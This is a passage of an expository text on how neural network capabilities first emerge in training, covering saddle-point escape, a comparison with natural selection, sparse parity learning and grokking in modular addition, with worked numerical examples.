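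Suppose *a* starts at 0.001 and *b* at −0.0005. The output is then slightly negative, so the network starts with a faint tendency to do the opposite of the task. The weight *b* rises because its rate depends on *a* and on the error, and *a* is positive. At about time 0.55, *b* and the output both pass through zero, and *b* keeps rising at the same pace. The output then follows the S-curve and reaches half the target at about time 8.3. This is a true first instance, because the network started with no trace of the right behaviour for training to enlarge, and the gradient produced that behaviour without any lucky change along the way. The case is common, since about half of all random starts give the two weights opposite signs.

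Noise can also free a network from a saddle point if it is added directly to the weights, but the noise from using different batches of examples may not be enough. In the two-weight network, the slope for *a* is *b* times the error, and the slope for *b* is *a* times the error. The error varies from batch to batch, but when both weights are exactly zero, both slopes are zero for every batch, so shuffling the examples cannot move the network. If noise added to the weights moved both to one millionth, the network would reach half the target 13.8 units of time later.

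The saddle point of the three-weight network is flatter. Near zero, the loss changes only with the product of the three small weights, so the surface has no downward curvature at the saddle. Mathematicians call such a saddle degenerate, and one with a direction of downward curvature strict. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a strict saddle. Those proofs do not limit how long the escape takes, and gradient descent without added noise can take exponentially long to pass a series of saddles. Noise shortens the escape if the saddle has downward curvature. A degenerate saddle has none, so both the guarantee of escape and the help from noise are weaker.

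### The same curve under natural selection

Biologists use nearly the same equation for a variant that natural selection favours. Let *p* be its share of the population and *c* the amount by which its growth rate exceeds that of its rivals. Then

d*p*/d*t* = *cp*(1 − *p*)

The equation includes the factor *p* because only carriers of the variant produce more carriers. The variant gains share only by displacing others, and fewer of them remain as it spreads, which is why the equation also includes 1 − *p*. When *c* is 2 and *s* is 1, this is the two-weight equation with a different letter. A variant that starts as one in a million would follow the two-weight column of the table exactly.

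With a growth advantage of 1% per generation, that variant would take about 1,380 generations to reach half the population, and would then seem to take over rather suddenly. Citrate users likewise existed for some 2,000 generations before they took over their flask. Their trait was also improving during that time, though, which the equation leaves out.

Both processes can produce a long plateau and then a steep rise, because in both the rate of growth is proportional to what already exists. But in gradient-based training, this proportionality comes from multiplying the weights together. The one-weight network has no such multiplication and learns fastest from exactly zero, a behavior with no counterpart in the selection equation.

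The two-weight network also differs from a population in that its output can grow from zero. The equation d*w*/d*t* = 2*w*(*s* − *w*), under which a zero product stays at zero, holds only for equal weights. In general, *a*² + *b*² replaces 2*w*. If *a* is zero and *b* is 0.001, the product starts at zero but grows, reaching half the target at about *t* = 7.6. The product stays at zero only if both weights are zero, whereas a variant's share stays at zero whenever the population lacks that variant.

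Training also adjusts every weight in the direction that helps, whereas a random mutation of many weights mostly moves in directions that make no difference. In a network with *n* weights, a random step typically brings only about 1/√*n* as much improvement as a gradient step of the same length. With a billion weights, that is about one thirty-thousandth, and half of random steps increase the loss.

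### When selection follows the gradient

Mutation and selection can nevertheless follow the gradient on average. Suppose a genome is a list of continuous numbers, and a fixed function gives each genome a fitness score. A parent produces a slightly altered copy, and one of the two becomes the next parent. Each is more likely to be chosen the greater its advantage in fitness. For a tiny mutation, the change in fitness is nearly the slope in the mutation's direction times the mutation's length. If every mutation is as likely as its exact opposite, the one that points uphill survives more often, so the average movement of each pair is uphill. Movements at right angles to the slope cancel. Averaged over all mutations, the step points along the gradient of fitness, which corresponds to the downhill direction of a loss.

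This result depends on several conditions:

- Fitness depends only on the genome, and not on the rest of the population or a changing environment.
- The genome has a fixed length, and its entries vary continuously.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- Each mutation spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises, and organisms do not exchange genes.

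A more complicated version drops the last condition and allows many mutations to spread at once, if gene exchange eventually mixes them through the whole population. That requirement excludes cases where one species splits into two. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) also connects the two processes. It reports that a class of evolutionary algorithms based on a model from population genetics is, in certain settings, formally equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which estimates the gradient from batches of examples.

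Agreement in the average direction is much weaker than equivalence, partly because the noise can differ. If two weights have slopes that average to zero over all the examples but always rise and fall together from batch to batch, SGD moves the weights up or down together, while random mutations that are equally likely in all directions move them independently. A defender of the comparison can reply that a varying environment would introduce correlations into selection too, but this changes the model and does not show that the correlations would match.

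Another objection concerns the size of the steps. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a learning rate that the engineer chooses. In the selection model, the average step depends on the size of mutations and on how strongly fitness affects survival, and it need not stay proportional to the slope. Engineers often use variants of gradient descent that also rescale the steps, but they choose between them because the variants train at different speeds and can reach different solutions, so the difference in step size may matter.

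The noise objection matters more for first instances. When both weights in the two-weight network are exactly zero, training on batches of examples doesn't move them. Random mutations would move them off zero immediately, and selection would then favour pairs with matching signs. But mutation does worse than the gradient just beside the saddle. With both weights at 0.001, a mutation that raises one of them by 10% reduces the loss by only one part in five million. In a finite population, luck in reproduction would easily outweigh an advantage that small, while backpropagation calculates the slope directly.

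The requirement that mutations be tiny also excludes many biological cases, as well as Avida, where every mutation affected a whole instruction. With changes that large, a lineage can cross a region where fitness is flat or lower, as some did on the way to EQU. In the limit of tiny mutations, where selection follows the gradient, lineages can no longer cross such regions, and selection, like gradient-based training, has no direction to follow where fitness is flat.

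### From saddle to saddle

The two-weight equation also describes much larger networks. Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but only multiply and add. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but its layers multiply one another, as *a* and *b* do. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that theorists still use these networks because they isolate how depth affects the course of learning while keeping the mathematics manageable.

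For larger networks of this kind, with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength *s*. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start in a suitable arrangement, the modes do not interfere, and each follows its own copy of d*w*/d*t* = 2*w*(*s* − *w*). The time needed to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so the network learns the strongest patterns first.

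For example, three modes with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25, each starting at one millionth, reach half their final size at times 6.9, 13.1 and 24.9. The loss starts at about 0.656, falls to about 0.156 as the network learns the first mode, then to 0.031 with the second and nearly zero with the third. On the plateaus between these drops, the network has learned some modes fully and the rest hardly at all. Each plateau lies close to a saddle point, so theorists call this saddle-to-saddle training.

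Saxe and colleagues compared their curves with simulations on 32 made-up items whose features followed a family tree. The curves were good approximations even for linear networks with small random starting weights, where the modes interfere at first. The curves also came close for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depended on the task. They also drew on an older result that any point short of the best solution where training of a linear network could stall is a saddle, not a local minimum. For networks with two layers of weights, *The Accuracy Well* (2026) cites a proof that continuous gradient descent reaches a best solution from almost every starting point.

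*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, as the starting size shrinks, training stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over that size, while the time it takes to move to the next saddle does not grow. In its formula, a mode of strength *s* switches on at about 1/(2*s*) times that logarithm. For the three modes above, this gives 6.9, 13.8 and 27.6, which are close to the exact times, and the relative error shrinks as the starting size does. During the plateau before the first mode appears, the directions of the weights line up with the patterns in the data before the network's output becomes noticeable, so a checkpoint could reveal preparation that does not show in the loss curve.

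The same behaviour appears in diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient of the output is a separate product of weights. In the two-factor networks of *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025), coefficients switch on one after another, each with its own waiting time. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) simulates products of three factors from starting weights of about 0.0001 and also finds separate stages. When the starting weights favoured one neuron, a calculation of growth times correctly predicted that it would become active first. The order in which abilities appear can therefore depend on the random starting weights as well as the data, even though the gradient drives the learning of each ability.

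### Deeper and nonlinear networks

Most networks in use are nonlinear, and theory only partly covers them. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers had proved that training moves from saddle to saddle in linear networks and in some two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, but not for the whole course of training in deeper nonlinear networks. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. It finds that training from small starting weights stays near one saddle after another, leaving each along a direction that had been growing unnoticed.

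Rawal and DeWeese have a theorem for the first escape in deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions. Near zero, such functions are almost straight lines, so the network initially behaves much like a linear one. The theorem supposes that the first *r* layers start with weights of size ε and that the others start at ordinary size. The escape time then depends on ε as follows:

| Layers with small weights | Escape time |
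|---|---|
| 1 | does not grow as ε shrinks |
| 2 | proportional to ln(1/ε) |
| 3 | proportional to 1/ε |
| 4 | proportional to 1/ε² |

The chains of one to four weights showed the same patterns. The total number of layers affects the time only through a constant factor, so a deep network need not have a long plateau. Saxe and colleagues had already found that very deep linear networks can learn quickly if the product of their layers starts at ordinary size. A plateau in a real training run is therefore weak evidence of a saddle at zero, unless the researcher also knows that several layers started small.

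The theorem also implies that the escape time is inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. Rawal and DeWeese tested this on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set the unknown constant from a single condition, then predicted the escape times for other targets and starting sizes. The predictions closely matched the measured times, and they also did so with stochastic gradient descent.

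One of their results is that if the target combines several nonlinear features and the network has a single output, the network learns a linear part of all the features together during its first escape. A single drop in the loss can therefore be the start of several abilities, none of them complete. The theory does not cover how or when the network later learns the nonlinear remainder of each feature.

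The theorem assumes that the network's starting output already leans slightly towards the target, so in that respect it describes the growth of a trace that was present from the beginning. The example with weights of opposite signs shows that a two-weight network can learn without such a trace. The theorem also requires a positive linear correlation between the inputs and the target. If the correlation is exactly zero, the slope that drives the first escape disappears, and any escape has to come from weaker, higher-order effects on a different timescale. For a hidden parity rule, where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, the individual inputs may all be uncorrelated with the answer.

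## Learning a hidden parity rule

Theorists use parity rules as a test case because knowing part of such a rule is no better than knowing none of it, and the argument against first instances depends on this condition. Networks trained by gradient descent can still learn parity rules, as long as they depend on only a few inputs.

### The task

Each input is a list of *n* signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of *k* of them, so it is +1 if an even number of those *k* signs are negative and −1 otherwise. The learner sees inputs and labels but has to find out which *k* positions determine the label. Theorists call the signs bits, and when *k* is small they call the problem sparse parity.

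If the label is the product of three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, there are eight equally likely cases:

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *ab* | Label *abc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | + | − |
| + | − | + | − | − |
| + | − | − | − | + |
| − | + | + | − | − |
| − | + | − | − | + |
| − | − | + | + | + |
| − | − | − | + | − |

Bit *a* matches the label in four of the eight rows, and so do *b*, *c* and the product *ab*. A learner that uses the product of two of the three relevant bits therefore does no better than chance. The same is true of any other wrong subset. When the product of its bits is multiplied by the label, the bits it shares with the correct subset cancel, and the product of the remaining bits averages to zero.

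With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 candidate subsets. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 25 examples nearly always leave only the right one. A programmer who knows the rule is a parity can find it quickly, even for large *k*, by treating each example as an equation in odd-and-even arithmetic and solving them together. The data therefore contain plenty of information, but gradient descent uses it differently, by following averages over many examples.

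### The cost of learning from averages

A statistical-query learner is a theoretical learning algorithm that has no access to individual examples. It queries the average, over all inputs, of a quantity calculated from an input and its label, and the answer can be off by up to a set tolerance. The gradient is an average of this kind, so the limits on such learners are a good guide to what gradient descent can do.

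Suppose the quantity always lies between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. The products for different subsets are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the query's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, so at most 100 subsets can have a correlation of 0.1 or more. For all the others, the error can make the answer the same whether or not the subset is the right one. In the worst case, each query rules out only 100 of the 19,600 candidates, so the learner needs about 196 queries.

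A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within 0.01 rather than 0.1 takes about 100 times as many examples. The number of queries times the number of examples per query is therefore at least roughly the number of subsets, which grows as *n*ᵏ for fixed *k*.

### A long plateau and a sudden drop

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained several types of network on sparse parity: two-layer networks with between ten and a thousand hidden units (the values a network computes between input and output), networks with a single hidden unit, and transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks received new random examples at every step, so they could not succeed by memorising.

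In many of these networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On small problems, the number of steps before the rise grew roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent proportional to *k*. This is close to the limit for statistical-query learners, although the networks started with no information that only a few bits mattered. At larger *n*, the growth was steeper and no longer closely matched the limit.

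Theorists have only partly explained this growth. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need at least on the order of *n*ᵏ⁻¹ steps, which researchers have proved only under extra assumptions. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that sign SGD, a variant of gradient descent, reaches the statistical-query limit. Sign SGD moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. Each example contributes to the gradient entries of all *n* bits, so about *n*ᵏ⁻¹ examples can replace *n*ᵏ queries.

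The number of steps does not show how the networks found the rule. Noise from the batches of examples might have shifted the weights at random until some units happened to pick out the right bits. The number of steps in such a search would also grow as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, and the first instance would then be due to chance. Alternatively, training might have been moving towards the rule all along without visibly affecting the loss.

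### Where the first slope comes from

We can work out the gradient of one hidden unit by hand, for example when *n* = 50, *k* = 3, and all 50 of the unit's weights start at the same small positive value.

1. The unit multiplies each bit by its weight and adds up the results. It is on if the sum is positive, which happens when more than half the bits are +1. Otherwise it outputs zero.
2. While the network's output is small, training pushes each weight in proportion to the average of (label × that weight's bit), counting inputs where the unit is off as zero.
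3. For a relevant bit, label × bit is the product of the other two relevant bits, because a sign multiplied by itself is 1.
4. For an irrelevant bit, label × bit is a product of four different bits.
5. When the unit is on, most bits are +1, so any two of them have the same sign slightly more than half the time (about 50.13%). The product of two bits therefore has a small positive average. The average for four bits is much closer to zero.

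The push on a relevant weight is 0.00115, compared with about 0.00007 on an irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, after Fourier analysis, which splits a function into simple components, here the products of subsets of bits. Random signs on the starting weights would change the directions of the pushes but not their sizes.

This is consistent with the table of eight cases. A learner that uses only two of the right bits gains nothing, but whether the hidden unit is on depends slightly on all 50 bits. The unit therefore correlates weakly with the product of every pair of bits, including the pairs that matter, which gives the network a gradient to follow before it can predict the label at all.

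But on a single example, the quantity averaged in step 2 is 0, 1 or −1, so the noise is far larger than the push. If the weights hardly move, the accumulated push on a relevant weight takes about 340,000 examples to equal the typical accumulated noise, or about 10,600 training steps with 32 examples per batch.

The push also strengthens as the relevant weights grow. Once they are three times as large as the others, it is about six times as strong as at the start, so their growth accelerates, as in the two-weight network. In about half of randomly initialised units, the push has the opposite sign and shrinks the relevant weights. This does not prevent learning, because the network needs only some units that respond mainly to the right bits. The output layer can combine these units to compute the product, which lowers the loss.

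### Progress during the plateau

If this account is right, something inside the network should change steadily during the plateau. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight from its starting value, and it rose while the loss and accuracy were still flat. Weights also drift when the labels are pure noise, so a rise alone would be weak evidence of learning, but the measure differed between learning a parity and training on noise.

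The researchers also found that wider networks did not show the speed-up expected from random search. If each hidden unit were searching at random for the right bits, a thousand units would amount to a thousand simultaneous searches, and the first success should come much sooner than with ten units. Units in one network do not train independently, so this result alone does not rule out random search. But the calculated slope and the steady movement of the weights make it an unlikely explanation for these networks.

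The gradient's direction therefore explains the first instance of sparse parity. The starting network contains a faint trace of the right product, but it also contains similar traces of the 19,599 wrong ones, and the right trace is as likely as not to have the wrong sign. Training on the labels picks out the right product. Someone who measured only accuracy would date the capability to the sudden rise in accuracy, long after training began to build it.

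### When the rule depends on many bits

The slope weakens quickly as more bits become relevant. For the same hidden unit with 50 inputs, the sizes of the pushes are:

| Relevant bits, *k* | Push on a relevant weight | Push on an irrelevant weight | Examples until the push on a relevant weight matches the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 140 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 340,000 |
| 5 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 83 million |
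| 7 | 0.000008 | 0.000001 | 6.7 billion |
| 25 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 77 million billion |

The exact numbers depend on when the unit turns on. If it turned on only when at least 29 of the 50 bits were +1, the push for *k* = 3 would be about four times as strong, but it would still decline steeply with *k*. When half the bits are relevant, the push on a relevant weight is no larger than the push on an irrelevant one.

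*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a limit on gradient-based training that holds for every network architecture. The right subset can be any of the 2ⁿ subsets of *n* bits, and the proof bounds how much the gradient depends on which one it is. If the gradient hardly depends on the subset, it gives training almost no information about which rule to learn.

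Their proof relies on the same geometry as the limit for statistical queries. With squared error as the loss, the gradient has two parts. One depends only on the network and the inputs. The other is the correlation between the label and the sensitivity of the network's output to each weight. Only the second part depends on the rule. The products for different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations, added over all possible rules, cannot exceed the average squared sensitivity, *G*². Averaged over the rules, this gives

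variance of the gradient across rules ≤ *G*² / (number of possible rules)

With 30 bits there are about a billion possible rules, and each extra bit doubles that number. The gradient therefore typically differs from one rule to another by at most *G*/32,768. If the rule uses exactly three of 50 bits, there are only 19,600 possible rules and the limit is *G*/140, which leaves a large enough gradient for training to use. The theorem also covers other common losses.

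Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input, on randomly chosen parities. The networks were large enough to represent any parity, but on inputs of around 30 bits they did no better than chance in a reasonable training time. The researchers attributed the failure to uninformative gradients rather than to local minima or saddle points.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) supports that distinction with a mathematical example: learning the parity of all *n* bits with a tree-shaped network in which each node combines two values. No bad local minimum of the relevant kind blocks learning, and a downhill path exists from the starting point analyzed. But any such path has an order of at least *n*/2, and paths of higher order are flatter at the start. A proof that a downhill path exists therefore doesn't show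 that training could find it in practice.

The theorem on gradient variance applies when the rule is one of many possibilities. It does not show that any particular rule is hard to learn, since a designer who knew the rule could build it into the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can solve the parity of all the bits. This left open why ordinary networks also struggle with that fixed rule. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) partly answered this question in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* by proving that, for any fixed parity above some minimal size, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns nothing meaningful from gradient descent with added noise. Their proof shows how fast the correlations between a threshold rule and products of many bits decay, the same decay that the table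 shows for a single unit.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) describes an exception. Abbe and Sandon point out that the 2017 theorem does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, because it concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs. With very small batches, each gradient carries information about particular examples, and a suitable procedure can reconstruct the parity from a list of them. They showed that training can do this in a manageable number of steps if the starting weights are carefully chosen, and that the choice does not depend on the right subset. In effect, the designer builds an algorithm into the starting weights. For ordinary networks with random starting weights, the evidence still indicates that parities over many bits are out of reach.

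### Changes that make parity learnable

Changing the distribution of inputs can create the partial credit that random signs rule out. Suppose each bit is +1 three quarters of the time. If the label is the parity of three bits, each of those bits has a covariance of 0.19 with the label, while every other bit has a covariance of zero. Even a learner that looks at one bit at a time can then find the rule. Barak and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Amit Daniely and Eran Malach, who proved that networks can learn sparse parities from a more helpful distribution of inputs. The rule is the same under either distribution, so whether gradient-based training can produce a first instance depends on the data as well as the capability.

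Intermediate targets also help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each showing one sloping line. The label was the product of the slopes, each counted as +1 or −1 depending on its direction. When they trained the network on this label alone, it learned the task with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained part of the network on the slope in each image, it reached a good solution within 2,500 steps. Without intermediate targets, the useful part of the gradient at the start of training was tiny compared with the noise when there were three or more images.

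Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a stronger contrast for a one-layer transformer that produces intermediate results before its answer. Without intermediate targets, any gradient-based method with finite precision needs many steps when the number of examples is limited. A single update is enough if the loss also scores the intermediate parities and the trainer supplies the correct earlier results as the model computes each new one. The difference may be so large because a product of five bits can be built from four products of two, which need far fewer examples. In the table, the push matches the noise at 140 examples for a product of two bits and at 83 million for a product of five.

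The intermediate rewards in Avida likewise made EQU reachable. But Kim and Suzuki's targets reveal which bits belong together, so the trainer supplies much of the solution, as Skinner did when he shaped a pigeon's behaviour. Kim and Suzuki also proved that the transformer can learn efficiently without the trainer correcting its intermediate steps, if it uses additional data to check them.

A wider network helps only under certain conditions. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that a network with on the order of *n*ᵏ⁻¹ units can reveal any *k*-bit parity of *n* bits in a single gradient calculation. For 50 bits and *k* = 3, the construction uses three units for each of the 1,225 pairs of bits, or 3,675 in all. If the rule uses bits 4, 17 and 31, the units for bits 4 and 17 produce a clear signal for bit 31. The gradient needs only moderate precision because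 the network already contains a detector for every pair.

The same paper proves that a single unit can also be enough if the error in the gradient is less than half the difference between the responses for relevant and irrelevant bits. For the unit in the hand calculation, this would mean an error below about 0.0006. Extra width can therefore replace precision, but only if the units cover the right combinations of bits, which a thousand randomly initialised units do not reliably do. Both results concern whether someone could read the rule from the gradient, and they do not show that the usual training steps would build a network that computes it.

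## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

The parity networks received new examples at every step. When training repeats a small set of examples instead, a network can memorise them all and still fail on all others. Some networks trained this way start to solve unseen examples long after they have fitted the training set. The training signal seems to explain this poorly, because the loss is already low when the new capability appears.

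### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations, mostly in arithmetic modulo 97, where 0 follows 96. Each number was a separate symbol, so the inputs did not show that 17 comes after 16. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table and answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to answer nearly all the examples correctly.

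The delay before generalisation depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25% to 30% of the entries took 40% to 50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data removed. With larger training sets, accuracy on unseen examples lagged less behind accuracy on training examples. On one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks did not generalise within the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

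### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step calculated from the whole training set.

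The trained network performs addition as rotation. It places the 113 numbers around a circle, where a full turn returns to the start, just as sums modulo 113 wrap around. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency. At frequency *k*, adding 1 to a number means turning by *k* × 360/113 degrees. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113, so at frequency 14 the rotations for 50 and 80 together end at the same point as the rotation for 17.

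1. The input layer gives each number the cosine and sine of its angle. Leaving out full turns, 50 lies at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these values to get the cosine of the combined angle: 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786. This is the cosine of 38.2°, which is where 17 lies. A similar formula gives the sine.
3. The output layer scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The candidate 17 gets the highest possible score, 1.

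One circle is not enough. The candidate 25 is eight places away from 17, and eight places at frequency 14 make almost a full turn, so 25 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. With equal weight on each, the totals for four of the candidates are:

| Candidate | Frequency 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
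| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The evidence that the network works this way is strong. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything from its output except the components at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the directions in the middle layer that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

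Four runs with other seeds also learned to add, using the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies. Any single frequency from 1 to 56 separates the answers equally well, so the random starting weights presumably determine which ones a network uses.

### Measuring the circuit before it shows

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the checkpoints and ask how far the circuit had grown. They used two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it shows how well the network would do with the circuit alone. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and keeps the rest. They calculated it on the training examples, where it shows how well the network could still do from memory. The measures divide training into three phases:

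| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss (circuit alone) | Excluded loss (circuit removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit thus began to form about 8,000 epochs before the loss on unseen pairs dropped. During that time the network relied less and less on memorisation for the training pairs, although the training loss hardly changed. On unseen pairs, the remaining memorisation masked the circuit's effect. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes these remnants as noise that hampers the general algorithm until clean-up. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies, the network solved unseen pairs better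 than the intact network did. As with the parity networks, anyone using accuracy to date the capability would place it much too late.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that researchers typically derive measures like these from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. This is a fair way to find out when this circuit grew, but nobody could have used it to predict the jump, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to make such predictions. Epoch 1,400 is also only when the curves visibly turn. If the circuit grows like the product in the two-weight network, it was already growing before then, but by too little to see.

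The jump also looks sudden partly because of how it is measured. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the choice of metric often makes the effect look striking, and that plots of the loss are less remarkable than plots of accuracy.

### What builds the circuit when the loss is already low

A network can answer every training example correctly and still have a loss above zero, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. Some gradient therefore remains, but the easiest way to lower the loss further is to make all the outputs larger, which does nothing for unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on this remaining gradient alone. In a typical run, the network never generalised, and they found no sign in the excluded loss that the circuit had formed.

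Their main runs also used weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step, so a weight that the gradient did not maintain would halve about every 690 steps. This penalises memorising, which takes more weight for every additional example, while the circle algorithm needs the same amount for ten pairs as for ten thousand. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers on three operations modulo 97 together and found that, as expected, they generalised sooner with stronger decay. The smallest model generalised after about 157,000 steps with weak decay, and after about 25,000 with decay ten times as strong.

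*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this into a testable theory. A memorising and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever produces the same outputs with smaller weights. On a small enough training set, that should be the memorising circuit. The theory therefore predicts that a network that has already generalised will return to memorising if training continues on too few examples, and that a training set of intermediate size will produce partial generalisation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, experiments confirmed both predictions, which is stronger evidence for the theory than a good fit to already known curves.

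Weight decay cannot be the whole answer, though, because it pulls every weight towards zero and contains no information about circles. The training examples must supply the direction. As decay weakens the memorised answers, the training loss would start to rise, and the gradient counters this by strengthening whatever lowers the loss. A partly formed circle circuit makes the right answer slightly more likely on all 3,830 training pairs, so the gradient strengthens it long before its output can outweigh the noise on unseen pairs. On this reading, the circuit gradually replaces memorisation while the training loss stays flat. This fits the fact that the restricted and excluded losses move in opposite directions during circuit formation.

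Runs with other amounts of data support the same conclusion. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network learned the unseen pairs immediately. With 10% or 20%, it had not learned them after 40,000 epochs. The long delay at 30% therefore seems to come from competition with memorising, so it is not evidence that training lacks a gradient towards addition.

### Rival accounts

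In modular addition, the restricted loss falls steadily over thousands of epochs, which makes it unlikely that the network finds the general solution by a random walk. Nanda and colleagues attribute the random-walk account to Beren Millidge, who suggested that a network that has fit its training set wanders among equally good arrangements of weights until it happens on a general one. Of the possible accounts, this one would most support the argument against first instances, because chance would have produced the capability.

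Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. Power and colleagues trained their million-step run without it. Nanda and colleagues also obtained grokking when they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden units at each step. Other researchers have traced some cases to instabilities in the method that sets the step size. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these instabilities implicitly push training towards simpler solutions, as weight decay does, but this is speculation.

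Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain delayed generalisation by the overall size of the network's weights. In their account, the training loss is low for any size above some level, while the loss on unseen examples is low only within a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training set first and move into that range much later. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) offers the simpler explanation that once the training loss has fallen far enough, the network can lower it further only by learning the right features.

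These accounts can all be partly true. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical models with no competing circuits. Circuit efficiency may therefore explain modular addition without explaining every case of grokking. For the first instance of addition, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because in every account except the random walk, something pushes the network towards the general solution before any test reveals it.

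### Whether the circuit was there at the start

Nanda and colleagues raise the problem of the first instance in an appendix that they label as speculation. They consider three possible explanations, which are random wandering, useful precursors and "lottery tickets". They find the last most convincing but suspect that all three contribute. According to the lottery ticket explanation, a random network contains faint, partial versions of many circuits, and the gradients average out to zero for the useless ones but not for the useful ones.

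Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again. These smaller networks, which they called winning tickets, reached about the same test accuracy as the full network in about as many steps. Some combinations of connections and starting values are evidently much easier to train than others. But a winning ticket still has to be trained before it can do the task, so the experiments show that its starting point was favourable, not that the capability was already present.

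Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, cite studies that found subnetworks inside random networks that perform as well as trained networks, without any training of their weights. However, researchers find these subnetworks by using examples of the task to decide which weights to delete. A network with only 1,000 weights has about 10³⁰¹ possible subnetworks, and nearly all are useless for any given task, so researchers rely on the examples to find one that works.

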